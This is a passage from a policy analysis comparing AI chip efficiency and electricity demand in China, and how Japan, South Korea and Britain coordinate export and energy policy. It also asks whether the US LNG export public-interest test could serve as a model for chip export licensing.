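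Huawei's energy-efficiency gap may widen. Epoch AI projects that Horinger's next building, due in 2028 with Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, will add 135 MW and 37,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3.6 kW per H100-equivalent. The building is unfinished and the estimate rests on several assumptions, so the ratio could easily be wrong, but the projection gives no reason to expect Huawei to close the gap soon.

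Chip policy can therefore raise electricity demand even when the amount of computing stays the same. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) reports that Beijing has told data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. A site that gets half its computing from Ascend systems and half from GB200s needs about 65% more power than it would with GB200s alone. Chinese limits on H200 imports have a similar effect. Excluding cooling, 100,000 H200s draw about 127 MW, while the same computing on Horinger's chips would draw about 210 MW.

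Giving up some efficiency for a larger system can be sensible for a country with spare power. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* argues that designers with plenty of power can make this trade, and notes that since 2011 China has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire American grid.

### Discounts for using domestic chips

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had increased subsidies that cut some large data centres' energy bills by up to half. To qualify, data centres had to use Chinese chips rather than Nvidia's. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other companies had complained about the higher cost of running Chinese chips.

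A discount of half roughly cancels the penalty. If a Huawei system uses 2.3 times as much electricity at half the price, its bill is

2.3 × 0.5 = 1.15

times that of an Nvidia system paying full price. The local government bears most of the extra cost and the company most of the remainder. The grid still has to deliver all of the extra power.

The discount looks less generous when compared with the cost of the chips. *“算电协同”勾勒出数字与能源融合新图景* (Wang Xiaoming, 2026) gives a national average power usage effectiveness of 1.34 for August 2026. At that ratio, Horinger's 170 MW becomes about 228 MW with cooling and losses, or 2 TWh a year if the site runs continuously. At $56 per megawatt-hour, the price Tom's Hardware gives for some Chinese regions in 2025, the annual bill is about $112 million. Halving it would save $280 million over five years, or about 4% of the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates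 the site has cost.

Wang Xiaoming, who teaches at the Inner Mongolia Party School, puts electricity at 60% to 70% of a data centre's operating costs. Both figures can be right, because operating costs usually exclude the purchase of the chips. The discount can offset the penalty for choosing Ascends, and it may influence which province a company picks, but it is too small to make up for a chip that is much worse at the company's work. It also doesn't increase the number of Ascends Huawei can make.

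### Horinger: enough power, too few chips

Horinger is a good test of whether abundant electricity can compensate for scarce chips, since it combines China's leading chip company with one of its best-supplied energy regions. Neither Huawei nor the government publishes the site's computing capacity, so Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated it for Epoch AI from satellite images:

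1. They counted and measured the cooling units on and around each building. AI servers give off far more heat than ordinary ones, so they excluded a zone with very little cooling.
2. From the heat those units could remove, they calculated that the four remaining buildings could support 286 MW of computing equipment.
3. They looked for signs of operation, such as water vapour above a cooling tower or the blurred colours that a spinning fan leaves in an image. Three buildings were running by August 2026.
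4. They used Huawei's estimated chip sales to work out which models were in the racks, allowing four months between sale and use.

The result was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together provide 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The range is wide because much of the method relies on inference. The central estimate is 7% of the computing power at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, and the upper bound is only about 12%.

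To match Colossus 2 with a larger Horinger, China would need 14 times Horinger's computing capacity, or about 1.13 million H100-equivalents. At 0.76 H100-equivalents per chip, that is about 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs.

| | Needed to match Colossus 2 | Available in China |
|---|---|---|
| Power, including cooling | 3.2 GW | More than 4,000 GW of generating capacity in June 2026 |
| Ascend 910C chips | 1.5 million | 907,000 sold by March 2026 |

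The 3.2 GW required is less than a thousandth of China's generating capacity. Connecting that much load at a single site would be hard anywhere, but China could spread it across several hubs. The main obstacle is the supply of chips. All the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026 would together provide only about 60% of Colossus 2's computing, and using them all for this purpose would leave none for Huawei's other customers.

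Extra electricity therefore lets China use inefficient chips but cannot replace missing ones. At about 2 kW per chip with cooling, filling one of the 1 GW pilot sites in the April plan would take roughly 500,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than half of the total sold by March.

Horinger's construction history is consistent with a shortage of chips. Epoch AI found that one building was structurally complete in February 2025, except for some cooling towers, but did not find it running until May 2026. A wait for chips could explain the 15-month gap, but so could late cooling equipment, since a crane was still standing over the building in March.

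Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, and cheap power does not give it more memory or more computing from each gigabyte. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026, and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. In the same period, the amount of computing Nvidia gets from each gigabyte is set to grow from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times.

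### Can Chinese chips use the forecast electricity?

The NEA's forecast implies that computing will add an average of 126 TWh of demand each year until 2030, equivalent to a constant load of 14 GW. Like the American load forecasts discussed earlier, it can be tested by checking whether the world could make enough chips.

Feith's Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, Huawei's output would need 0.4 to 1.1 GW, including cooling. Even at the worse ratio projected for the newer chip, the upper figure would be about 1.9 GW.

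Huawei's 2026 production therefore accounts for a small part of a typical year's growth in the forecast. Ordinary servers and other companies' AI chips must provide much of the rest, and the forecast may also assume that Chinese chip production will rise several times over. Smuggled Nvidia chips also contribute. Feith cites estimates that they made up about a third of China's total AI computing by the end of 2025, but energy planners can hardly predict when more will arrive.

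The forecast could also be too high, as some American ones were, though recent growth gives it some support. Electricity use by internet data services rose 44% in the first half of 2026, according to Wang Xiaoming, which is faster than the growth of about 36% a year needed to reach 800 TWh by 2030. An overestimate would do less harm in China than in the United States, because computing would account for only 6% of demand and factories or electric cars could use much of the surplus.

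### Has central authority produced coordination?

Beijing has succeeded in getting data centres built near its energy supplies. According to the NEA's first annual review of AI and energy, electricity use for computing in the eight hubs grew by an average of about 39.5% a year over three years, and by 66.5% in Inner Mongolia (Wang Yunshan, *去年我国已建成四十二个万卡级智算集群*, 2026). Inner Mongolia's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years (Xinhua, *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub*, 2026). The capacity figure is the better evidence, because inefficient chips also push up electricity use.

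Several projects linked power generation and data centres from the start. At Horinger the state power company Huadian built 360 MW of wind and solar with dedicated lines to data centres, covering 43% of their electricity, according to Yang and Zhang. Later phases should raise this to more than 86%. In July 2025 a project in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, began running wind, solar, batteries and a data centre as one system, with the public grid as backup. Local authorities then approved more than 1 GW of further wind and solar for direct supply.

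An American developer would need agreement from several separate bodies to build something similar, whereas Chinese officials can reserve the land and the power together. They also face much less public opposition, which China Money Network's *China's Data Center Boom* (2026) lists as one of China's advantages. Building this quickly can harm residents. Cottier and Bye's satellite images show that builders demolished villages to make room for the Horinger data centres.

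Matching the finished sites to users has gone less well. The credit rating agency Dagong describes low use of computing capacity, with temporary shortages in some regions and long-idle equipment in others. It gives no national figure for idle capacity. For the Horinger site, Epoch AI uses a reported rack occupancy of about 76% across the surrounding development zone. Some of the empty racks may be waiting for new servers, so this is weak evidence of waste.

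People close to the programme admit to similar problems. Yang, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *算电协同的战略升维与制度破局*, find mismatches in location, timing and institutions, although they work at a research institute under the industry ministry, one of the four bodies behind the April plan. Wang Xiaoming supports the policy but concedes that computing and power planning are not yet closely linked. These admissions are more credible than the success stories in state media because the writers had little reason to exaggerate the faults.

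Money is part of the difficulty. The NDRC can put a solar farm and a data centre in the same county without settling which owner pays for the battery between them. The China Securities Journal (2026) found that data centre investors, renewable energy companies and grid operators have no standard way to divide costs and revenue, so many companies hesitate to invest much. Chang Yang, an executive at the solar company Jinko Power, told the newspaper that the west has plenty of wind and sun but that the rules for selling green power between provinces need work.

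Most computing clusters also run as fixed loads. Operators could delay some training until the wind picks up, but they have little financial reason to do so. In 2025, the share of available power that the grid used fell to about 94% for wind and 95% for solar, according to Dagong. This does not prove that the siting policy failed, because data centres were too small a part of national demand to prevent the drop. But the western hubs have not yet solved the surplus of renewable power that they were partly meant to address.

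The government plans to reduce idle computing by sharing it. *算力互联互通行动计划*, a national action plan, aims to link most public computing centres through common standards by 2028, so that a user in one region can rent spare capacity in another. This already happens on a small scale. A company in Yiwu, in the Xinjiang desert, supplies 2,000 petaflops of computing to the carmaker Changan in Chongqing to train self-driving software. The Chongqing government plans to expand the arrangement, and its *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) makes the city's data bureau and its development and reform commission jointly responsible.

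Export controls make it harder for Chinese data centres to share computing capacity. Because Nvidia chips are scarce, the data centres have a mixture of Nvidia, Huawei and other processors, and Dagong lists the difficulty of managing different types together among the industry's main problems. Software written for Nvidia chips must be changed to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. A company in Shanghai that is short of Nvidia chips may therefore be unable to use idle, well-powered Ascend capacity in Inner Mongolia until its engineers have rewritten the code.

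## Trade and energy in one ministry or several: Japan, South Korea and Britain

China's planning commission handles both electricity and purchases of American chips, but another ministry runs the country's export controls. Japan puts export licensing, chip policy and electricity under one minister. South Korea did too until October 2025, when it moved responsibility for electricity to a new climate ministry. Britain has kept export licensing and energy in separate departments since 2008. If sharing a ministry were enough to make officials weigh exports against power supply, Japan would be the most likely place to find an example.

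| | Japan | South Korea | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licensing | Economy ministry (METI) | Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Chip industry | METI | Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources | The same business department, since 2026 |
| Electricity | METI's energy agency | Ministry of Climate, Energy and Environment | Department for Energy Security and Net Zero |
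| Process linking data centres and power | Watt-Bit council | National power plan, in preparation | AI Energy Council |

### Japan's economy ministry

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) licenses exports of sensitive goods under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, through its Trade and Economic Security Bureau. Its Commerce and Information Policy Bureau is responsible for semiconductors. The Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, which has its own commissioner but belongs to METI, handles electricity. All three answer to the same minister, who can settle a dispute between them without taking it to the cabinet. Career officials change posts every few years, so someone in licensing may well have worked on energy.

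METI oversees both export controls and energy, as if one US secretary were in charge of both BIS and the Energy Department. But the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) runs telecoms policy. A data centre needs a fibre link as well as a power line, so METI cannot plan sites alone.

The two ministries work together on this through a public-private council called Watt-Bit ("watt" for electricity and "bit" for data). In October 2024, their joint expert group had proposed steering AI data centres towards power infrastructure. According to METI's slides for a government reform meeting, on 20 February 2025 the prime minister called for a council and wanted a direction by June. The council first met a month later. Its draft founding terms cover data centre development mainly in terms of power and telecoms infrastructure, and do not mention export control among its purposes.

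### What the Watt-Bit council has decided

According to the minutes of the council's first meeting, a participant explained that data centres mostly apply for grid connections in city centres, while solar panels and batteries are elsewhere. Strengthening the main grid takes a long time, which is consistent with the ten years Song and colleagues give for planning and connecting a data centre in Tokyo.

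METI published the council's Report 1.0 on 12 June 2025. The draft, MIC and METI's *ワット・ビット連携官民懇談会取りまとめ1.0（案）* (2025), proposes that the government keep encouraging data centres to spread across the regions, study how batteries and generators at data centres could help make better use of the existing grid, and develop software that shifts computing work to match the power supply. The next day, the cabinet approved an energy white paper promoting the same approach, according to ECCJ's *Government approves Energy White Paper, promotes ‘Watt-Bit Collaboration’* (2025).

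The working group's minutes from May describe one way to connect data centres sooner. Spare capacity on a local network changes through the day with solar output. Tracking it in real time would require new forecasting systems, which cost money and take time to develop. Until those are ready, the grid company could find the year's lowest spare capacity for each hour of the day and offer that amount to a customer who agrees to a fixed daily pattern of use.

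Suppose a substation has between 20 and 90 MW free at 1 pm, depending on the day, and between 5 and 30 MW free at 7 pm. The data centre could draw 20 MW at 1 pm and 5 MW at 7 pm, the lowest amounts free on any day. This arrangement needs only a new kind of contract, but it wastes most of the spare capacity, and the grid company would recalculate the amounts every year. A company spending billions of yen on chips may not accept a power supply that could shrink the following April.

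For the longer term, the council has worked on criteria for new clusters of data centres. Inzai, near Tokyo, has about 50 data centre buildings, and the industry wants more clusters the size of Inzai and central Tokyo combined, which is 60 to 70 buildings. In the minutes of the third meeting, from August 2025, one participant estimated the Tokyo region's demand at about 2 to 3 GW and urged the council to look for sites suited to American-sized projects of several hundred megawatts to 1 GW. The working group then discussed requiring sites to have gigawatt-scale power within about ten years. Such a site would need either 275-kilovolt lines or several 154-kilovolt circuits.

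Council members also favoured giving local governments a leading role in choosing the sites. In April 2026 the national government selected Satsumasendai, a south-western city with a nuclear plant, as a promising area for a "GX Strategic Zone". The scheme aims to concentrate investment in green and growth industries. Shulman Advisory, a consultancy, reported that the city hoped for final designation around the summer. MIC was about to start seven trials of moving computing work between data centres.

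The council's draft report mentions chips only once, in a remark that shifting workloads will require cheaper GPUs. This is probably because a flexible data centre needs spare chips. An operator that pauses its chips for four hours a day loses a sixth of its computing, so it needs 20% more chips to do the same work. When chips are scarce, few operators will pay for the extra chips. American export policy helps determine how many Nvidia chips Japan can buy and at what price, so it affects how flexible Japanese data centres can afford to be.

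The council came closest to addressing METI's other work at its second meeting, when a participant reported the working group's conclusion that later discussions should take account of economic and energy security, including geopolitics (minutes of June 2025). METI groups export control under economic security, so this could have led to a discussion of export controls and energy together. But the site criteria that followed seem to cover only infrastructure, cost and relations with local communities.

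There is no documented case of METI changing an export licence because of power supply, or a power plan because of an export licence. The Watt-Bit council was not meant to make such decisions. METI does not normally publish its discussions of individual licences, so its officials could have considered licensing and power supply together in private.

### South Korea divides its trade and energy ministry

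South Korea had kept industry and energy policy in one ministry for 32 years. On 7 September 2025, President Lee Jae Myung's government announced that it would combine energy with environment policy instead, to strengthen its response to climate change (Jung, 2025, *Environment ministry to take over energy policy in gov't reorganization*). The National Assembly passed the change on 26 September, according to the law firm Shin & Kim (2025), and it took effect on 1 October.

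| Moved to the Ministry of Climate, Energy and Environment | Stayed with the trade ministry |
|---|---|
| Electricity and the grid | Oil, gas, coal and minerals |
| Renewable energy and hydrogen | Overseas nuclear projects |
| The domestic nuclear industry | Trade and industry policy, including chips |
| More than 20 state energy companies, including the electricity utility KEPCO | Export licences for most strategic goods |

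Supporters wanted one ministry to settle the long-running conflict between environmental regulators and energy officials who favoured industry. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the change to make climate and energy policy more coherent. The Asia Business Daily closely links the new ministry to President Lee's plan to put AI at the centre of economic growth.

Critics expected the split to replace old conflicts with new ones. The Asia Business Daily's *Separation of Industry and Energy After 32 Years* lists disputes between ministries, inconsistent policy on nuclear power and renewables, and higher electricity costs for the public. Academic societies for nuclear and resource engineering also objected, and The Asia Business Daily's *Five Academic Societies, Including the Korean Society of Resource Engineers* (2025) reports widespread worry about dividing energy between two ministries.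 Resource engineers had some professional interest in this, since their field stayed in the smaller ministry.

The critics' case is strongest for projects that now need both ministries. The climate ministry decides how much electricity should come from gas, while the trade ministry oversees the gas supply. Responsibility for nuclear power is also split. KEPCO, which led construction of the UAE's Barakah plant, answers to the climate ministry, but the trade ministry kept overseas nuclear projects.

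A chip factory could gain or lose from the split. The old ministry promoted the chip industry and oversaw KEPCO, so one minister could push for a power line to a new factory. That minister now has to persuade a colleague who also has climate targets to meet. But the climate ministry handles both power lines and their environmental reviews, so officials there might be able to speed up construction.

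It is too early to tell which effect is larger. A transmission line can take ten years, and the ministry is 14 months old. Early on, it set up task forces in eight regional environment agencies to mediate local disputes over renewable energy, according to Argus Media's *S Korea sets up task forces for renewable bottlenecks* (2025). The task forces could eventually help data centres and factories, but that was not their stated purpose.

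South Korea is preparing its next national power plan, which takes account of AI demand and grid constraints, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea Country Commercial Guide*. If the trade ministry gave the planners its forecasts of chip production and exports, they could estimate the power needed by both the factories and the country's own data centres. It is unclear whether the ministry does this, but the plan should reveal more.

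No documented decision shows the merged ministry weighing an export licence against power supply before the split. The reported objections to the reform concern nuclear power, electricity prices and efficiency. If officials had relied on the merged ministry to coordinate chip exports with the grid, opponents would have had good reason to mention it. The absence of that objection is weak evidence, because few people outside the ministry would have known about such coordination.

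### Britain's separate departments

On 7 February 2023 the British government broke up its Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy. Some of its work went to a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), as DSIT (2026) records, and energy went to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. Export licensing was already separate from energy, having belonged to the Department for International Trade since 2016. That department merged with the remaining business teams in 2023, so licensing moved closer to industrial policy but remained separate from energy.

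In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The trade department was renamed the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). By October the renamed department was issuing notices to exporters together with the Export Control Joint Unit, which handles licences (*Notice to exporters 2026/24*, 2026).

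*Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the business department also gained responsibility for AI infrastructure and semiconductors. One British department therefore handles export licensing, chip policy and data centre policy, but not electricity, for the first time since the AI boom began. The combination seems to be a by-product of closing DSIT, since the government's stated reasons were growth and innovation.

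The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimates that reorganising departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity. MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) reports that some of DSIT's work had still not been assigned to a department more than seven weeks after the government announced it would scrap the ministry.

### The AI Energy Council

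Before the reorganisation, Britain linked AI and energy through a council. The technology and energy secretaries co-chaired it, and civil servants from both departments ran it. Under the terms in DSIT's *AI Energy Council* (2025), the council would meet quarterly for a year, advise on AI's power needs, and suggest locations with spare grid capacity. Its members included the energy regulator Ofgem, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), power companies, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the chip designer Arm.

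| Meeting | Main subjects | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2025 | Computing forecasts and terms of reference | Work on demand, grid capacity, sites and business models |
| 30 June 2025 | Forecasts and regional grid capacity | Support for a forecasting group and a short project on connections |
| 1 December 2025 | Growth zones and speculative grid requests | Members to assess growth of 6, 8 and 10 GW |
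| 13 April 2026 | Cutting data centre demand when the grid is short | Energy department to work with a sub-group on the details |

Epoch AI predicted at the AI Energy Council's first meeting that AI could need tens of gigawatts by 2030, according to the minutes (AI Energy Council, 2025). In June NESO gave members a smaller forecast for Britain, where it said data centre demand could triple by 2030, to about 7% of the country's electricity. It also showed them a map of the grid, with room for new connections in the north of Scotland and bad congestion in south-east England (AI Energy Council, June 2025).

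That map is relevant to the AI Growth Zones, where the government offers data centres faster grid connections and cheaper power. Council members agreed in June to help find ways to open up grid access in less congested areas, partly through the zones. DSIT (2025) published the full package for the zones in November, and ministers presented it to the council on 1 December. Members then asked how the government would choose the zones (AI Energy Council, December 2025). They seem to have had some influence on the policy's direction but not on the choice of sites.

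There were three zones at that point and five by November 2026, each able to host more than 500 MW of data centres, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). Five zones of 500 MW would host 2.5 GW of data centres. The government wants 6 GW by 2030, so it also needs bigger zones or data centres elsewhere.

Bambridge (2026), in *UK energy regulator demands guarantees to stem ‘speculative’ data centers*, reports that Britain's queue for grid connections grew from 41 GW to 125 GW, and that data centres account for at least 80 GW of it. Britain's peak electricity demand is about 45 GW. Ofgem responded in July with proposals to make developers show that they are serious.

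By the April 2026 meeting, the energy department was considering three ways to fit more data centres onto the grid. It could cut their supply in emergencies, offer connections with agreed limits, or pay them to reduce demand voluntarily. Technology companies preferred the voluntary option, and several members warned that poor incentives could push computing abroad. NESO thought that 6 GW was manageable but that going further would need more work (AI Energy Council, 2026).

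Export licensing does not appear in the minutes of these four meetings, and nobody from the trade department is on the attendance lists. The council could not have discussed actual licences anyway, because its terms allow members to share only information cleared for public release, which would exclude an exporter's customers and quantities. A British body that wanted to compare licences with power supply would need a closed session for officials.

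The council's future is also uncertain. One of its two parent departments no longer exists, its terms called for a review after 12 months, and it appears to have published no minutes since the April meeting. But some of its people still connect the departments. Kanishka Narayan, who co-chaired the last two meetings as AI minister, now works in both the prime minister's office and the business department. Lord Vallance, who was a minister in both DSIT and the energy department when he co-chaired the December meeting, now chairs the government's AI Taskforce. Giving one minister two departments costs much less than merging them, but the next reshuffle can end the link.

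### Power as insurance against a chip shortage

HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) is the British document that comes closest to connecting chips with power. It sets tests for data centres that want government help, and justifies the 6 GW target partly by the risk that "global compute supply becomes constrained". Strategic data centres that pass the tests get quicker access to grid connections, and some of the most important can also generate their own power while they wait to be connected.

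The argument works if foreign cloud companies stop selling computing to British users, but not if Britain cannot get chips. Filling 6 GW would take about 2.8 million GB300s at 2.12 kW each, or 1.8 million at the higher figure of 3.4 kW. That equals nine to fourteen orders large enough to have required investment in the United States or security guarantees under the withdrawn American draft rule of early 2026.

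A later rule could include something similar. British planners could prepare by estimating how much of the 6 GW would have chips under different American policies, much as the AI Energy Council asked members to compare 6, 8 and 10 GW of demand. The business department would be the natural source for the chip estimates, and the energy department for the power estimates.

### What these governments can license

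None of these countries controls exports of the leading AI chips as the United States does. Japan's most important chip-related controls cover manufacturing equipment, including 23 types added in 2023. South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Britain's main strength is in chip design. All three import nearly all of their most powerful AI chips, so they cannot supply their own data centres with these chips by refusing export licences.

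Their licensing decisions also affect electricity demand more slowly. If METI stops a Japanese company from selling a machine to a Chinese chip factory, the factory may make fewer chips a year or two later. Most of the lost electricity demand will be in China, so Japanese grid planners have little reason to ask about the licensing decision. South Korea has a closer connection because a large change in memory exports would affect how much power its factories use, though a single licence would rarely matter.

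The lack of a documented joint decision is therefore weak evidence against merged ministries, which may seldom have had such a decision to make. But without one, neither Japan nor pre-2025 South Korea is proof that merging the departments is enough.

Siting data centres near power is a fairer test, since all three governments had an obvious reason to do it. Japan's merged ministry still needed a prime minister's instruction and the cooperation of a second ministry. Britain, with separate departments, had named three growth zones by December 2025, while Satsumasendai in Japan was still a candidate in April 2026. Having one minister for industry and energy did not give Japan a clear lead, but this does not show that separate departments are faster, because the schemes differ and Japan is looking for gigawatt sites over about ten years.

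Taiwan would be a better place to look for a decision that covers both chip exports and electricity, because its economics ministry oversees both export control and energy, and TSMC's factories use a substantial share of the island's power.

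## Natural gas export permits as a precedent

Before the US Energy Department approves exports of liquefied natural gas to most countries, it routinely considers how they would affect American energy prices. There is no documented case of Japanese or South Korean officials similarly weighing an export licence against electricity supply. US export control law once allowed a comparable test for any goods in short supply, but Congress removed it in 2018. BIS would probably need a new law before it could refuse a chip licence purely because of the effect on domestic energy.

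### The public interest test

Under section 3 of the Natural Gas Act, the Department of Energy must approve an export unless it finds that the export "will not be consistent with the public interest". Opponents therefore bear the burden of showing harm. Federal judges read the section as creating a presumption in favour of exports, according to the department's *Order Denying Request for Rehearing of Final Order Granting Long-Term Authorization* (2026), which concerns CP2, a large terminal under construction in Louisiana.

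The test does not apply to exports to 18 countries, including Canada, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore, whose trade agreements with the United States guarantee equal treatment for gas. The department must approve exports to these countries without changes or delay. But most American LNG goes to other countries, according to Rigzone's *DOE Approves 13 Pct Increase in Plaquemines LNG Exports*, so the test still covers most of the trade.

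The same exemption would not suit chips. Singapore gets automatic approval for gas, but BIS treats it as a smuggling risk for advanced chips.

The Energy Department decides only whether the gas may leave the country, while FERC decides whether a company may build and run the terminal and usually leads the environmental review. In November 2026, FERC approved a large expansion of the Sabine Pass terminal in Louisiana, but the terminal's owner, Cheniere, was still waiting for other approvals before committing to build, according to MarineLink's *Cheniere Gets Federal Approval for Major Sabine Pass LNG Expansion* (2026).

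### The 2024 pause and the study

In January 2024 President Biden paused new approvals of gas exports to countries outside the exemption, and the Energy Department began to update its analysis (Nolan, *The Biden Administration Releases Sobering New Report About the Impacts of LNG*, 2024). The department's last economic study was from 2018, when American terminals could export less than a third as much. The pause did not affect existing terminals, and seven of them shipped record volumes in 2024, according to DeSmog's *DOE Study Finds LNG Exports Don't Just Hurt the Climate*.

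The new study, the Department of Energy's *Energy, Economic, and Environmental Assessment of U.S. LNG Exports* (2024), came out that December. Its economic part used three linked models:

1. A global model estimated how much American LNG other countries would buy under different climate policies, with more or less technology for capturing carbon.
2. A model of the US energy system calculated the price at which American producers would supply that gas and still meet demand at home. Producers develop the cheapest gas first, so higher exports require more expensive wells.
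3. A household model divided the extra cost by region and income.

The department then compared levels of exports. One level was 23.7 billion cubic feet a day (Bcf/d), the amount that terminals already operating or under construction in December 2023 could ship. In the main alternative, exports matched foreign demand. Under current policies that was 56.3 Bcf/d in 2050, but in one scenario where the world reached net zero emissions it was 17.2 Bcf/d. The department did not estimate how likely each scenario was.

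The table shows the effect of raising exports from 23.7 to 56.3 Bcf/d under current policies. Gas prices are in 2022 dollars per million British thermal units (Btu).

| Measure in 2050 | Change |
|---|---|
| Wholesale gas price at Henry Hub, the main trading point | From $3.53 to $4.62, or 31% |
| Household gas price | 4% (3% to 7%, depending on gas supply) |
| Yearly gas and electricity costs, by region and income | $8 to $123 more per household |
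| GDP | 0.2%, or $80 billion |

Household prices rise much less than wholesale prices, presumably because much of a gas bill pays for pipes and local service. Wholesale prices rise by about three cents for each extra Bcf/d exported, which officials can use as a rule of thumb. By that rule, CP2, which can export 3.96 Bcf/d, would add about 12 cents.

### Disputes over the estimates

Then Energy Secretary Granholm warned in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Energy Jennifer M. Granholm* that unrestricted exports would cost the average household "well over $100" more a year by 2050. This was a misreading, since $123 was the highest increase for any group and applied to the richest households in New England, as the Department of Energy points out in its CP2 order. The increase for the poorest households was at most $80, but as a share of income, the cost was 8 to 10 times higher for them.

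The Department of Energy received more than 100,000 comments on the study and answered them in a 2025 document with the same title, *Energy, Economic, and Environmental Assessment of U.S. LNG Exports*. Resources for the Future, a research institute, thought the study's estimated price increase was too low because the model assumed that producers would respond very strongly to higher prices. Gas companies thought it was too high. Commonwealth LNG noted that exports had grown by more than 500% since 2010 while the Henry Hub price had fallen by 40%.

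That comparison proves little, because American gas production also boomed in those years and prices might have fallen further without exports. The 2026 figures have the same problem. The EIA's *U.S. LNG exports rose 23% in the first half of 2026* (2026) reports the increase in exports, but Enerdata's *US Henry Hub gas prices declined by 6% despite record summer heat* (2026) gives a summer price of $2.93, lower than a year before. The department used a model instead of historical data partly because so many things had changed at once.

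Industrial gas users worried about winter, when exports peak and gas stocks are already falling. The department conceded that it had not modelled short-term price swings. This omission is serious for electricity planning because a grid is most likely to run short in extreme weather.

The study also relied on government energy assumptions from early 2023, before utilities sharply raised their data centre forecasts. Oil Change International's *Pay Baby Pay* (2026) argues that LNG terminals and gas-powered data centres will need the same gas, and that the average wholesale price from 2026 to 2040 could be 80% higher than in the past decade. Oil Change International campaigns against fossil fuels. Its figures also include inflation, so the real increase would be smaller.

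Gas exports do compete with power plants for fuel, though. An efficient gas plant burns about 6.5 million Btu per megawatt-hour, so CP2's daily exports could fuel roughly 26 GW of power plants. All the H200s that Nvidia could sell to China under the 2026 cap would need about 1.08 GW, so a single gas permit can affect far more electricity than the whole H200 policy.

Blocking CP2 would not necessarily give American data centres another 26 GW, because they are short of turbines, power lines and grid connections, and gas producers can drill more wells. Data centres can also afford the higher gas price. Even the full increase of $1.09 in the study would add only about $7 per megawatt-hour to a gas plant's fuel costs. For a 1 GW data centre running constantly, that is $62 million a year, which is small compared with the billions of dollars its chips cost.

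### Approvals since the pause

President Trump lifted the pause in January 2025. The Energy Department gave CP2 conditional approval in March, before it had finished reviewing comments on the study. It resumed final decisions after publishing its replies to those comments in May (LNG Prime, *US DOE to start issuing final orders for pending non-FTA LNG export*, 2025).

Granholm had used the study's numbers to urge caution. Under Trump, the Department of Energy kept the numbers but called the price effects "relatively modest" and found that the evidence supported further exports. Environmental groups including Earthjustice and the Sierra Club had used the same study to argue that the department should refuse further exports (*Comments of Earthjustice, Natural Resources Defense Council, Sierra Club, and WE ACT*).

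Such different readings are possible because the Natural Gas Act does not define the public interest. Since January 2025 an executive order has required the department to consider the economy, jobs and the security of allies. The department also follows its own 1984 guidelines, which assume that markets usually allocate gas best. Officials can use a study to estimate how much prices might rise, but they still have to decide how large an increase is acceptable.

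CP2 shows how long the process can take. Its owner applied in December 2021 and had permission to export to the exempt countries within five months. Final approval for the rest of the world took until October 2025. The Sierra Club and another environmental group then challenged the approval in court, and in March 2026 the department refused to reconsider it. The owner expects CP2 to produce its first LNG in late 2027.

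The Department of Energy has continued to approve exports. On 1 December 2026 it allowed the Corpus Christi terminal in Texas to export 15.45% more liquefied natural gas, according to *Energy Department Approves Additional LNG Exports from Corpus Christi LNG* (2026).

However, permits are a poor guide to how much gas will be exported. By the end of 2023 the department had approved exports of 48.45 Bcf/d to countries outside the exemption, but only about half of that capacity was operating or under construction. The 2026 licences for H200 sales to China were also a poor guide to how many chips would be exported.

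### Would the same test work for chips?

| | LNG | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the domestic effect | A national benchmark price and established models | Depends on whether chips or power is scarcer, which varies by company and place |
| Useful life | Terminals run for decades; CP2's first permit lasts until 2050 | About five years |
| Exporters | Seven terminals in 2024 | A few chip designers, but many resellers and buyers |
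| Public information | Applications, objections and decisions are public | Licence applications are confidential |
| Technical change | Gas stays the same | Each generation does more computing per kilowatt |

The biggest problem in copying the gas test is that exporting gas tends to raise American electricity prices, while exporting chips either reduces demand on the grid or leaves it unchanged. If 100,000 H200s go abroad instead of to a powered site in Texas, the Texas grid has about 137 MW more for other customers. A test based only on domestic energy would therefore almost never count against a chip export. The United States could lose training capacity, however, and officials would have to decide how much of it to give up for a given number of megawatts.

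No public benchmark measures that loss. The Energy Department can apply its three-cent rule to any gas terminal, but a similar rule for chips would need revising whenever the main shortage shifted between chips and power.

Speed matters too. The LNG study and the replies to comments together took about 16 months, longer than it took Nvidia to start and stop shipping H200s to China. A chip buyer who waited as long as CP2 did for final approval would lose almost four years of a five-year product life.

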